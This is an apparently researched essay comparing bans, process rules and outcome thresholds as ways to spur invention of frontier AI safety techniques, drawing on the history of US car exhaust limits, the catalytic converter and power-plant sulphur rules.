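# Can outcome-based safety thresholds for AI force the invention of better safety techniques?

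## Three kinds of safety rule and how each could lead to invention

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as systems that can handle a wide range of tasks and match or exceed the best existing systems, so older models stop qualifying as better ones appear. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on their own. The same abilities could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

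Developers try to lower the chance of harm with safeguards, which may be technical (training a model to refuse certain requests) or organisational (limiting who may use it). They also run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Neither safeguards nor evaluations are mature. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation*, an essay on what law could do for safety research, says that AI still lacks its equivalent of the three-point seat belt. It also says that scores on many safety tests rise with general ability, so a more capable model can be mistaken for a safer one.

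A government can forbid a dangerous technology, prescribe the steps its makers must take, or set a measurable limit on harm, called a performance standard, and let the makers choose how to meet it. Many of the safety techniques frontier AI needs do not exist yet, so it matters which kind of rule leads people to invent them. The record of environmental regulation needs a closer reading than it gets in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that disputes the supposed trade-off between safety and innovation and holds that the environmental cases "prove that performance standards drive breakthroughs". That record runs from the US car exhaust limits that preceded the catalytic converter to the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land.

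American policy on frontier AI already mixes these kinds of rule. In August 2026, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was regularly holding back new models on criteria it had not specified. Three states had passed laws about safety frameworks, in which developers publish which risks they test for and what they do when they find them. The group's full blueprint, ARI (2026), would have the federal government define when such a framework is adequate. That definition could set a limit on harm or add to the list of steps developers must follow, depending on what it measures.

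### The forms of rule

A flat prohibition forbids an activity however safely someone does it. A town that bans private fireworks bans them even for trained pyrotechnicians. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a complete ban to a roadblock and cites an AI example, the Italian data protection regulators who at first barred ChatGPT from the country.

A process rule requires steps such as testing, planning, documenting and publishing, but doesn't require a particular result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the food-safety plans that US regulators require of meat and poultry plants. The firm charts its production line, lists the hazards at each stage and picks the points where it can control them. For each point, it sets a limit, decides how often to check and writes down what it will do when a check fails. Inspectors may read the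 plan and the records. The firm chooses its own limits and equipment and can start without anyone's approval, but it breaks the rule if it ships contaminated food.

An outcome threshold is a measurable limit on the harm or risk itself, and the regulated party chooses how to meet it. For example, a building code might require that everyone can get out within a set number of minutes. The builder could meet that limit with wider stairs, more doors, a smaller building, or a design no architect has thought of yet.

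Two other kinds of rule resemble these but work differently. An equipment rule specifies a device or method, or leaves only one option in practice, such as a particular type of valve or a pipeline made from a certain grade of steel. A proxy limit caps something easy to measure that stands in for the harm, such as a car's speed or the computing power used to train an AI model. Every measured limit is a proxy to some degree, since even a limit on sulphur from a chimney doesn't measure lung disease directly. To decide which limits to treat as proxies, one can check whether a safer technique changes the measurement. A cleaner furnace lowers the sulphur figure, but better brakes don't lower a car's speed, so inventing them doesn't make the speed limit easier to meet.

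Capability thresholds can be confused with outcome-based thresholds. AI companies write capability thresholds into their safety frameworks as levels of dangerous ability at which they promise further safeguards. These thresholds trigger action but don't set a limit on harm.

### Forcing a technique and spreading one

Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have split technological change into three stages, described in *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002). Invention is the first development of a new product or process. Innovation is bringing it to market, which a firm can do without inventing anything by using someone else's neglected idea. Diffusion is the gradual spread of the product or process among potential users.

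Many successful rules work only at the last stage, adoption. When the United States took lead out of petrol, mostly in the 1980s, refineries had to raise octane by other means. The economists Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell found that tighter limits led more refineries to adopt the technology that replaced lead. Removing lead was a large gain for public health, but their study measured adoption rather than invention. Other rules do not even increase adoption. In an earlier study of new American houses, Jaffe and Stavins found no detectable effect of state building codes on the use of insulation, possibly because many codes required no more than builders already did.

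A technology-forcing rule requires, by a set date, a result that no available technique can yet deliver at acceptable cost. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example. Congress set emission standards that no existing technology could meet, and it did not specify what device should meet them. An electricity company challenged this approach, but in *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a state could impose limits that were not yet feasible if national air quality standards required them, and could close a plant that failed to comply.

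The difficulty is setting a limit's stringency, meaning how far it goes beyond what existing techniques achieve. Jaffe and colleagues write that regulators can usually assume some improvement is possible but cannot know how much. Regulators must therefore either ask for little or risk requiring something nobody can do, which would lead to closures and political trouble.

### When research pays

A simple calculation shows why the deadline and the threat of enforcement matter as much as the number in the rule. Suppose a coming limit will force a developer out of the market unless it invents a new technique. Staying in the market is worth V. The research costs R and succeeds with probability s, and the government enforces the limit on time with probability q. If the government lets the deadline slip, the developer can keep selling whether or not it did the research, so the research makes a difference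 only if it succeeds and the government enforces the limit. Its expected return is s × q × V, and the research pays if that exceeds R.

The figures below are invented for illustration, with V = 1,000, s = 0.2 and R = 100.

| Rule the developer faces | Expected return on research | Worth spending 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, firm enforcement (q = 0.9) | 0.2 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 180 | Yes |
| Threshold, doubtful enforcement (q = 0.4) | 0.2 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 80 | No |
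| Ban, with one chance in ten that success gets it lifted (q = 0.1) | 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 | No |
| Process rule | Nothing extra | No |
| Threshold that an existing method already meets, where a new one would save 300 (q = 0.9) | 0.2 × 0.9 × 300 = 54 | No |

With these numbers, the threshold no longer makes research worthwhile once q falls below one half. Tightening the limit helps only up to a point. If a stricter limit cuts the chance of success to 0.1, then even with certain enforcement the expected return is only 100, which just covers the cost. A stricter limit probably also lowers q, because a minister who would have to shut down an entire industry is more likely to grant a delay, and firms know this. Firms also know more than the government about what a solution would cost, and they have a strong incentive to say it would ruin them. Jaffe and colleagues describe a theoretical remedy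 by Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, in which the government threatens regulation and eases the threat as the firm completes successive stages of the research.

Under a ban, q is instead the chance that a working technique gets the ban lifted. Nobody has promised to lift it, so the inventor has to persuade a legislature or an agency that the activity is now safe, often without being told what would count as safe. The inventor may also have to pay for all the research before learning whether the ban will be lifted. A ban with a published test for lifting it would have a much higher q and would in effect be an outcome threshold.

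A process rule itself gives a developer no incentive to invent better safeguards, because one that tests, documents and publishes has complied whether its safeguards are ordinary or excellent. Fear of lawsuits, customers' demands and conscience may still lead developers to fund the research. Coglianese and Lazer count it as an advantage that firms under such rules are free to experiment and look for more innovative solutions. Firms do have that freedom, but it doesn't provide money for the research. Process rules may do more for the invention of tests, because a firm that must look for hazards has to work out how to find them. Regulators need such tests too, since they cannot write an outcome threshold until somebody knows how to measure the outcome.

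The last row describes the most common situation. If a known method meets the limit, the developer can stay on the market without new research, so the only gain from research is lower costs. Here the saving would have to exceed about 556 for the research to be worth the risk.

The formula leaves out rival developers. With rivals, each developer may prefer to wait and copy, because knowledge is hard to keep to oneself. An outside supplier has no product for the government to remove, but it could earn more from patenting a technique that every regulated firm needs than the technique is worth to any one of them. Jaffe and colleagues mention this ready market as a reason why even rules tied to the best available equipment can sometimes encourage invention. More often, they think, such rules keep technology from improving, because if a firm shows that a better method is possible, the regulator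 may hold it to that higher standard.

### Taxes, permits and the economists' ranking

Once a firm meets a threshold, doing better earns it nothing. For that reason, many economists prefer to put a price on each unit of harm. One way is an emissions tax, which charges the polluter for every tonne. Another is a system of tradable permits, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit and lets firms buy and sell them. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes, exactly its limit, and could get down to 60 with a new technique that costs $5 for each tonne cut. The limit gives it no reason to use the technique. With a tax of $20 a tonne, the factory would save $15 on each of the 40 tonnes it cut, or $600 in all.

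Scott Milliman and Raymond Prince produced the ranking that later economists have cited and corrected most. In 1989 they ranked five policies by how much a firm would gain under each from adopting a cheaper way to cut emissions. Permits sold at auction came first, emissions taxes and subsidies for cutting pollution second, and free permits and direct controls last. Jaffe and colleagues explain how this order was corrected. When a better technique spreads, the price of permits falls for every firm, including those that never adopted it, so auctioned permits give no stronger incentive than free ones if each firm is too small to move the price. The falling price also reduces the gain from adopting, which does not happen under a fixed tax. The corrected order puts taxes first, both kinds of permit second, and direct controls last.

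It is unclear how much this matters. Parry (1997), in *Pollution Regulation and the Efficiency Gains from Technological Innovation*, calculated that for innovations that lower the cost of cutting pollution by 10 percent or less, using permits instead of a tax typically makes the research market less efficient by under 6 percent. Montero (2001), in *Permits, Standards, and Technology Innovation*, found that the order can also reverse when few firms compete. Standards can then give firms more reason to do research than permits do, because each firm also considers how its research will affect its rivals. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so it looks more like Montero's market than the textbook market with many competitors.

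Requate (2005) raises a more basic objection in a survey, noting that Milliman and Prince mainly modelled the adoption of existing techniques. Driesen (2003) raises the same doubt about permits in practice. *Does Emissions Trading Encourage Innovation?* questions whether trading encourages new techniques rather than the use of well-established ones. A plant with no cheap way to cut its own pollution has the strongest motive to search for a new one, but trading lets it buy someone else's reduction instead.

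In 2002, Jaffe and colleagues found very little data on pollution control and almost none on technology-forcing rules. They found better evidence on energy use. Between 1958 and 1993, rising energy prices brought new and more efficient home appliances to market, whereas efficiency standards worked largely by removing the worst models from sale. They concluded that taxes and permits probably do more than direct controls to encourage technological change at all three of its stages. Their evidence supports that view well for diffusion but only weakly for invention.

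Economic theory about AI rules is even more recent. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a game between a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose model and the specialists who adapt it to particular uses. In this game, weak standards on the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than having no standards. Adequate standards on both the creator and the specialists commit each to its share of the work and can raise both safety and performance. The game covers how much effort each side makes, so it is more relevant to how strict standards should be than to whether they lead to invention.

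### What a regulator can measure

Taxes, permits and thresholds all require someone to measure the harm. That requirement plays a large part in the legal scholar Cary Coglianese's classification of rules. With David Lazer, he sorted rules by the stage at which they intervene in a firm's activity. Technology-based rules (the equipment rules above) intervene when the firm acts, performance-based rules (outcome thresholds) intervene at its output, and management-based rules (process rules) intervene when it plans.

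The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, from a 2018 study of high-hazard industries, draws on his later version. It classifies rules by whether they command a means or an end, and whether they aim at one cause of the problem or at the whole problem. Installing a specified valve is a means aimed at one cause. Keeping sulphur dioxide below a set level is an end aimed at one cause, and taxes and permits belong in the same category. Running a safety management programme is a means aimed at the whole problem. A general duty to avoid accidents, with liability for a firm that fails, is an end aimed at the whole problem. The National Academies also warn that some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean a management programme. Anyone who confuses the two can credit a process rule with inventions that a threshold produced.

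Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where firms differ widely and their outputs are hard to monitor. Coglianese and Crum think AI meets both conditions, because a general-purpose model has too many uses for one test to cover, and the outputs that matter may be too numerous to list, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They think rules that prescribe a method would work no better. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate through postal codes. They allow exceptions for narrow tasks. For example, regulators can test a car's AI-assisted brakes the same way as any other brakes.

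They favor process rules because measurement is difficult. The evidence they cite, lower toxic emissions and fewer foodborne illnesses, shows that such rules can reduce harm, but not that the rules lead to new techniques. The innovation they want to protect is mostly in new uses of AI rather than new ways to make AI safe.

Schuett and colleagues address invention more directly. They assume that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices but lack incentives that match the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They advise regulators to start with broad principles under close supervision and make the rules more specific over time. But a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" specifies a result without a numerical threshold. A developer deciding whether to fund research cannot tell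 in advance what would satisfy the principle, so its estimate of q is less reliable.

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns against treating measured limits as a panacea and urges regulators to examine enforcement and unintended consequences closely. A firm may find a way to pass the test without reducing the harm.

### The questions for each case

The fact that a cleaner machine followed a rule does little to show that the rule led to its invention. Three questions apply to every case. Did a new technique appear, or did an old one spread? Who invented it, and who paid for it: the regulated firm, a supplier, a government laboratory, or customers through higher prices? And did the technique appear or spread because of the form of the rule?

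The last question is the hardest to answer, because techniques also improve without any rule. In the appliance study, a substantial part of the gain in efficiency came with the passage of time, and neither energy prices nor standards explained it. To credit a rule with an invention, we therefore need to show that the invention came after the rule, that existing techniques could not meet the limit, and that firms expected the government to enforce it. We also need some sign, from company records or from places without the rule, that the work would otherwise have come later or not at all.

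## US car exhaust limits and the catalytic converter

In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut the three main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90 percent within six years and let them choose the method. They eventually made most of the cuts with the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe that turns the pollutants into harmless gases. But the converter was invented before the law, and the government postponed the deadline several times.

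### What carmakers could do before 1970

In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit of the California Institute of Technology showed that car exhaust was a major cause of smog in Southern California. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) traces the search for a remedy from there. Factories and mines could already buy catalytic devices to clean their fumes, and in the 1950s Eugène Houdry, an oil-refining engineer, patented a converter for cars. In 1957 a research group set up by the carmakers reported that converters were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, the unburnt fuel that helps form smog. But the group warned against expecting them on cars soon, because it had found problems with noise, heat, size and slow warm-up, and because the lead in petrol poisoned the catalyst.

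California was the first to test whether a limit would bring the catalytic converter to market. A 1963 state law required exhaust controls on new cars starting one year after the state certified that practical devices existed at a reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could fit nothing before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from teams of outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls, none of which used a catalyst, on 1966 models. They changed the carburettor settings and spark timing, and all except Chrysler added a pump that blew in extra air to burn more of the fuel. Chrysler's method was cheaper than the suppliers' devices, and the other carmakers' methods cost about the same as those devices.

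California's limit was also an outcome threshold, and it got cleaner cars onto the road a year earlier than the industry had said was possible. But the carmakers could meet it by adjusting the engine, so the suppliers who had spent millions on converters sold none. The first federal limits, for 1968 models, had the same effect. In January 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented a paper called "We've done the job—What's next?" Johnson recounts that Heinen questioned whether exhaust harmed health and estimated that further technology would cost the country $10 billion.

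### Why Congress set the numbers itself

Until 1970 federal law let the Department of Health, Education and Welfare set exhaust limits, but only at levels that existing technology could reach. The department's secretary told Congress in 1967 that this approach had not worked well, and that technology "tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. Judge Leventhal (1973) quoted that testimony in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* as part of the background to the 1970 law. He also mentioned a 1969 Justice Department suit accusing the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

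Party politics then led to stricter proposals. According to Tao, Garnsey and colleagues (2009), in *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation*, Senator Edmund Muskie first proposed limits that existing technology could meet. President Nixon responded with a stricter target for 1975 and a 90 percent cut as a research goal for 1980. Muskie then proposed making the 90 percent cut compulsory by 1975, and Congress passed his bill.

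The Clean Air Act Amendments, which became law on 31 December 1970, required cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year than in 1970, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976 than in 1971. The limits were 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car with no controls emitted 87, 8.7 and 3.5 grams per mile respectively, according to the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' hearings volume *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked them with a standard laboratory test. Volkswagen later cheated on this kind of test with its diesel cars.

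Because the limits were written into the statute, the EPA could suspend a limit for just one year, and only if four conditions held: the delay was essential to the public interest, the carmakers had made every good-faith effort to meet the limit, they had shown that the technology was not available, and a National Academy of Sciences study had not shown otherwise. A longer delay required a new Act of Congress.

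### How the converter works

Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons come from fuel that has not burnt completely. Nitrogen oxides form when the engine's heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. An engine that burns its fuel hotter and more completely therefore emits less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but more nitrogen oxides. Congress limited all three at once, so tuning the engine could do much less to help carmakers meet the limits.

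The first converters, called two-way or oxidation converters, deal with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Exhaust flows over a support coated with a little platinum, often with palladium, and the metal speeds up reactions with whatever oxygen is left in the gas:

- carbon monoxide becomes carbon dioxide (2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂);
- hydrocarbons become carbon dioxide and water.

A three-way converter also contains rhodium, which helps to strip the oxygen from nitrogen oxides, for instance by passing it to carbon monoxide (2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂). Burning off carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons takes spare oxygen, but spare oxygen interferes with removing nitrogen oxides. The converter removes all three pollutants well only when the engine takes in about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With slightly more air, it stops removing nitrogen oxides, and with slightly more fuel, it stops removing carbon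 monoxide and hydrocarbons. Ordinary carburettors could not hold the mixture that steady, so carmakers added a sensor that measured oxygen in the exhaust and a small computer that kept correcting the fuel supply.

Both types needed unleaded petrol. In 1957 the carmakers' group had written that developing a lead-resistant catalyst seemed more practical than removing lead from fuel. But from 1974, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, EPA rules required unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. The exhaust limit therefore depended on a second rule that specified the fuel, because no carmaker or catalyst firm acting alone could have converted refineries and filling stations across the country.

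### The moving deadline

Volvo asked for a one-year suspension of the 1975 limits in March 1972, and Ford, General Motors (GM), Chrysler and International Harvester soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused them all in May on thin evidence. Carmakers and suppliers had reported on 500 test cars, but only one had met the limits and none had run for 50,000 miles. EPA staff took the carmakers' readings and adjusted them for lead left in fuel, ageing of the catalyst, differences between prototypes and production cars, and the option of replacing the converter once. Ruckelshaus concluded from the adjusted figures that the carmakers could probably comply.

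The four American companies argued in court that "available" technology meant technology that existed when they applied for a delay. Judge Leventhal rejected this, because engineers could go on improving a design during the two years before production. He allowed the EPA to predict what they would achieve, but required the prediction to have a reasoned basis. In February 1973 the court concluded that wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one, and sent the case back to the EPA. A threat to close the car industry was never very believable, because by the court's own figure 28 percent of American workers outside farming depended on it.

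By the time of the new hearings in March, the technology looked much better. Six GM cars had finished 50,000 miles, three of them within the limits and two just outside. Ruckelshaus judged that models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass. He still granted the delay in April, because nobody had mass-produced converters, the industry would need more than ten million in the first year, and one faulty part could halt assembly lines across the country.

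He replaced the suspended limits with interim ones. For most of the country, these were about half the 1974 levels, and he thought most models could meet them without a catalyst. For California, which had a tenth of national sales, he set stricter limits so that cars with conventional engines would need converters. The California limit was written as an outcome threshold, but because he had chosen it to get converters into production, it worked almost like an equipment rule for that year.

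The table shows the model year in which each decision placed the original limits.

| Decision | Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, December 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
| EPA, April and July 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 1978 |
| EPA, March 1975 | 1978 | 1978 |
| Congress, August 1977 | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide | Dropped; 1.0 gram per mile from 1981 |

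The EPA granted the 1975 delay out of concern that converters might give off dangerous amounts of sulphates, which turned out not to happen.

In the earlier calculation, every delay lowered q, the chance that the government would enforce the limit on time. The delays did less harm to research on two-way converters than to research on controlling nitrogen oxides. Interim limits still took effect in 1975, and most cars needed converters to meet them, so the two-way research became useful almost on schedule. The interim limit for nitrogen oxides stayed at 2 grams per mile from 1977 to 1980, and firms that had called 0.4 impossible ended up with a permanent limit of 1 gram per mile.

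A looser limit also changed which research was worth doing. Chrysler was developing a "lean-burn" engine, which used extra air to burn fuel more completely and needed no converter, but could not meet a strict limit on nitrogen oxides. After the 1975 delay, the company said freezing the limits until 1979 could "open new doors" for the engine. Congress did not grant the freeze that year, and California tightened its own limits. Chrysler then cut its planned production of lean-burn cars from 200,000 to 65,000. Some observers blamed the rules rather than the engine.

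### Who invented it and who paid

Dexter concludes that firms outside the car industry developed most of the core technology. Universal Oil Products, which worked with catalysts in oil refining, began researching converters in 1957, and Engelhard, a precious-metals company, began in 1964. For the three-way system, Engelhard made the platinum and rhodium catalyst, while the German company Bosch supplied the oxygen sensor, electronic control and fuel injection. Volvo and Saab, the first carmakers to sell the system, contributed fairly little to its technical development.

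Tao and colleagues describe events from the perspective of Johnson Matthey, a British precious-metals firm. In 1962 the firm set up a catalyst research group, which worked on fumes from nitric acid plants and smells from food factories. The group followed events in California but stayed out of the car business in the 1960s. In early 1971, when the new American law had been published and lead was being phased out of petrol, the board had to decide whether to enter. It approved a plan to reach full production within three years. The firm filed a patent that year on a platinum catalyst with added rhodium, and tested its converters on engines at Ricardo, an engineering consultancy.

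The converter also needed a better support for the catalytic metal. Early converters held the metal on loose pellets, which wore away, or on ceramic honeycombs, which cracked under the heat and shaking of a car. In 1972 the glassmaker Corning, using a process licensed from the chemical company ICI, produced a honeycomb that survived these conditions. Johnson Matthey coated the channels with alumina, which gave the metal a large surface to sit on, and worked out how to apply the coating on a moving production line.

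Tao and colleagues rely heavily on interviews with Gary Acres, who led the research, and they call Johnson Matthey the key innovator. Dexter instead describes Engelhard and Universal Oil Products as the key innovators and mentions Johnson Matthey mainly as one of Ford's suppliers. But in both accounts, chemical and metals firms did the decisive work on catalysts.

The carmakers also spent heavily. In 1975 one observer estimated GM's investment in converters at about $215 million. GM developed its own pellet design and built complete converters for American Motors. Honda instead designed an engine that burnt a rich fuel mixture near the spark and a lean one elsewhere. In December 1972 the EPA certified that the engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter.

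Buyers paid about $110 more for a 1975 car with a two-way converter. They recovered some of that through better mileage, because the catalyst cleaned the exhaust and carmakers could tune the engine for efficiency again. The EPA later estimated that the full set of controls used to achieve the 90 percent cut cost about $746 per car.

### What the patents show

In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) used patents to test whether the limits were linked to invention. They searched American patent records by keyword and technical class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results, and found 2,098 successful applications by firms between 1970 and 1998. Suppliers filed roughly 1,150 and carmakers about 950. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the emission controls on a new car, with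 a lag of at least a year. They estimated how closely patenting followed that cost in each of seven periods, allowing for the general level of invention in the car industry.

Patenting by both carmakers and suppliers rose with the strictness of the limits in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress had just passed or was passing its two most demanding laws. The link was far stronger in the first period (a coefficient of 0.061, against 0.003). Patenting fell from the mid-1970s and stayed below fifty patents a year until the late 1980s. For 1978–81 the estimated link was weakly negative. Lee and colleagues connect this with the delay Congress granted in 1977. They also suggest that the industry may already have had the three-way converter by the mid-1970s, leaving less to invent.

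The study also tested the economist Michael Porter's idea that strict rules can make a country's firms more competitive by pushing them to innovate first. American firms became somewhat more inventive than foreign ones in the early 1970s, but the result was weak and did not recur in the 1990s.

These numbers fit the view that strict limits encourage invention and postponing them discourages it. But the series starts in 1970, so it doesn't show how much firms were inventing before the law. The cost of emission controls is also an imperfect measure of strictness, because it depends partly on what firms have already invented. And every firm in the sample faced the same kind of rule, so the study can compare strict limits with lax ones, but not with an equipment rule or a tax.

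Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the exhaust limits with the safety rules that led to airbags. They argue that a rule's results depend heavily on how the government carries it out. The same carmakers faced both demands at about the same time. In 1970 the safety regulator ordered them to equip front seats, by July 1973, with protection that worked without any action by the passenger. The regulator could postpone its own deadline, and progress on airbags was intermittent. The EPA could not grant a long delay without going through Congress, and Gerard and Lave think carmakers took its deadlines more seriously for that reason.

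Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, find this explanation incomplete because it assumes that carmakers could have developed both technologies in the time allowed, and ignores how hard each was and how well carmakers and suppliers worked together. With only two cases, nobody can separate the effect of a firmer regulator from that of an easier engineering problem. In an earlier paper, which Tao and colleagues summarise, Gerard and Lave consider competition between firms and uncertainty about the technology besides enforcement, and they warn that a demanding limit does not guarantee a breakthrough.

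### Did the law force an invention or only its use?

Sceptics are right that the basic idea of the two-way converter existed before Congress made carmakers buy it. Houdry had patented a converter, and California had certified three by 1964. In Schumpeter's terms, the law brought about innovation, by taking a neglected invention to market, and diffusion, by putting it on most new cars.

However, the 1964 converters could not have met the new limits. A 1975 car needed a catalyst that lasted 50,000 miles, a support that did not crack and a way to make both by the million. The durability and cracking problems were still unsolved when the Act passed. The three-way system counts more clearly as a new technique. Chemists had known for some years that rhodium could remove nitrogen oxides, but a working system also needed the sensor and the fuel control. Dexter dates serious work on it to the early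 1970s, when firms could see that the new limits required a major innovation and the electronics were becoming cheap.

California and the federal government already used outcome thresholds in the 1960s, and carmakers responded by adjusting their engines. In 1970 Congress kept this kind of rule and only made the limits stricter, so the use of outcome thresholds could not by itself have produced the catalytic converter. It did allow several approaches to compete, including pellet and honeycomb converters and engines designed by Honda and Chrysler. Congress could hardly have named the best device in 1970, since the three-way system did not yet exist.

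The limits also had unplanned effects. Johnson describes the sensors and processors that controlled the fuel mixture as an early step in computerising the car. Engineers later managed the whole combustion process electronically, and the limit on nitrogen oxides fell from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 0.07 in 2004.

### When firms gain by seeming unable

Firms can exaggerate the cost of a solution, and they can also avoid looking for one. The economist Dennis Yao modelled this problem in 1988, using the car industry as his example. In his model, the regulator does not know how capable the industry is and judges it by its results, which gives the industry a reason to do less research. Steven Puller's 2006 model added rivalry between firms. In it, a firm may innovate less to avoid a stricter rule, or innovate to bring about a rule that costs its rivals more than it costs the firm.

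The carmakers' behaviour in the 1960s fits the model of holding back. A confidential Justice Department memorandum, which the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works printed with its hearings, describes an agreement among them to share patents on pollution controls and to take no competitive advantage of one another. In 1964 the industry told California that it needed until the 1967 models to control exhaust, while Ford was preparing to do so for 1966. An internal Ford document recommended that the later date "remain our public posture". Chrysler had already built its system into some 1964 cars for Los Angeles County, yet it joined the others in asking for more time. A Ford engineer told an outside inventor that if GM and Chrysler did not control their exhaust, Ford could stay competitive without controlling its own.

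The memorandum is a prosecutor's case, and no court tested it because the suit ended in a settlement, the consent decree of October 1969. The carmakers admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to end their joint arrangement. Much of the memorandum's evidence, though, is in the companies' own words.

An example with invented figures shows why the patent agreement mattered. Suppose a stricter limit would cost each carmaker 100, and a carmaker that alone could meet it would take 150 in sales from its rivals. That carmaker would gain 50 by revealing a working device. If it had to share the device at once, it would gain no sales and lose 100. A supplier, by contrast, pays none of the cost and earns money on every converter it sells.

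That is largely how the deadlock broke after 1970. In 1972 Engelhard announced that one of its converters had stayed within the 1975 limits for the full 50,000 miles. Ford, an Engelhard customer, objected that the test had used specially clean petrol and oil and had not followed the official driving cycle. Johnson Matthey also presented results to the EPA that contradicted the carmakers. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel treats the EPA's hearings as a way to produce such knowledge for the firms and their suppliers as well as the agency.

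Suppliers have interests too, and they naturally overstate what they can deliver. Ruckelshaus therefore gave the most weight to testimony that went against the speaker's interest. He wrote that he might well have discounted the carmakers' warnings of production trouble if no one else had given them. But Walker Manufacturing, which made catalyst containers, gave the same warning in even stronger terms, though it would lose sales from a delay. That persuaded him to phase converters in.

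A supplier could lose business by contradicting a customer in public. Engelhard officials said that Chrysler punished their company for doing so by dropping it as a supplier and turning to Universal Oil Products. Chrysler said its reasons were economic. Dexter suggests that Engelhard could take the risk because it was large and profitable in other markets. A small company with no other products might have kept quiet.

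The carmakers' united opposition also broke down. Honda's engine undercut the claim that nobody could meet the 1975 limits. In 1973 Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, but GM testified that its converters were ready. GM had a large investment to recover, and the converter would improve its cars' mileage, which was the worst of any American maker.

Much the same happened with nitrogen oxides. In early 1975 a GM vice president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California published tests of a Volvo fitted with one. Allowing for 50,000 miles of wear, the car emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half the original limit, and it used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos sold elsewhere. Congress was then considering whether to delay the limits until 1985 and perhaps drop the nitrogen oxide limit. Critics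 pointed out that the car had a small engine and expensive fuel injection, and that its sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. Even so, Dexter thinks the test probably did much to keep the federal limits as tough as they were. Volvo had a commercial reason to go first, because Swedish wages and the krona were rising and it needed something to justify the price of its cars in America. By early 1978 GM had decided to put three-way converters on all its American cars from the 1981 model year.

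Britain gives some idea of what would have happened without the law. It had Johnson Matthey's chemists and catalyst, but its government set no comparable limit in the early 1970s and its carmakers resisted the device. Johnson Matthey developed its converter for the American market.

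## Sulphur limits on power plants under three successive rules

The Clean Air Act of 1970, which set the car limits, also led to limits on power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the nose and throat and helps to cause acid rain. Coal-burning plants emitted most of America's total. The industry faced a limit on emissions per unit of heat (1971), then a required percentage of removal (1979), then a national cap with tradable permits (1990). Bellas and Lange (2008), in *Impacts of Market-based Environmental and Generation Policy on Scrubber Electricity Usage*, treat such changes as natural experiments, because the form of the rule changed while the pollutant and the industry stayed the same. Coal prices, railway charges and the maturity of the technology also changed, so the comparison is only roughly controlled.

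### How a scrubber works

Sulphur in coal combines with oxygen as the coal burns. A scrubber takes the resulting sulphur dioxide out of the exhaust before it reaches the chimney. In the most common design, nozzles spray the gas with a mixture of water and ground limestone. The sulphur dioxide reacts with the limestone, and air blown through the mixture then turns the product into gypsum, which the plant can sell for wallboard:

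- CaCO₃ + SO₂ → CaSO₃ + CO₂
- 2CaSO₃ + O₂ + 4H₂O → 2(CaSO₄·2H₂O)

These wet scrubbers now remove at least 95 percent of the gas. Dry scrubbers cost less but remove only 80 to 90 percent. They spray a fine mist of lime, which the hot exhaust dries to a powder. EPA (2024) advises against using them on coal that would give off more than 3 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu (British thermal units, a measure of the heat in the fuel).

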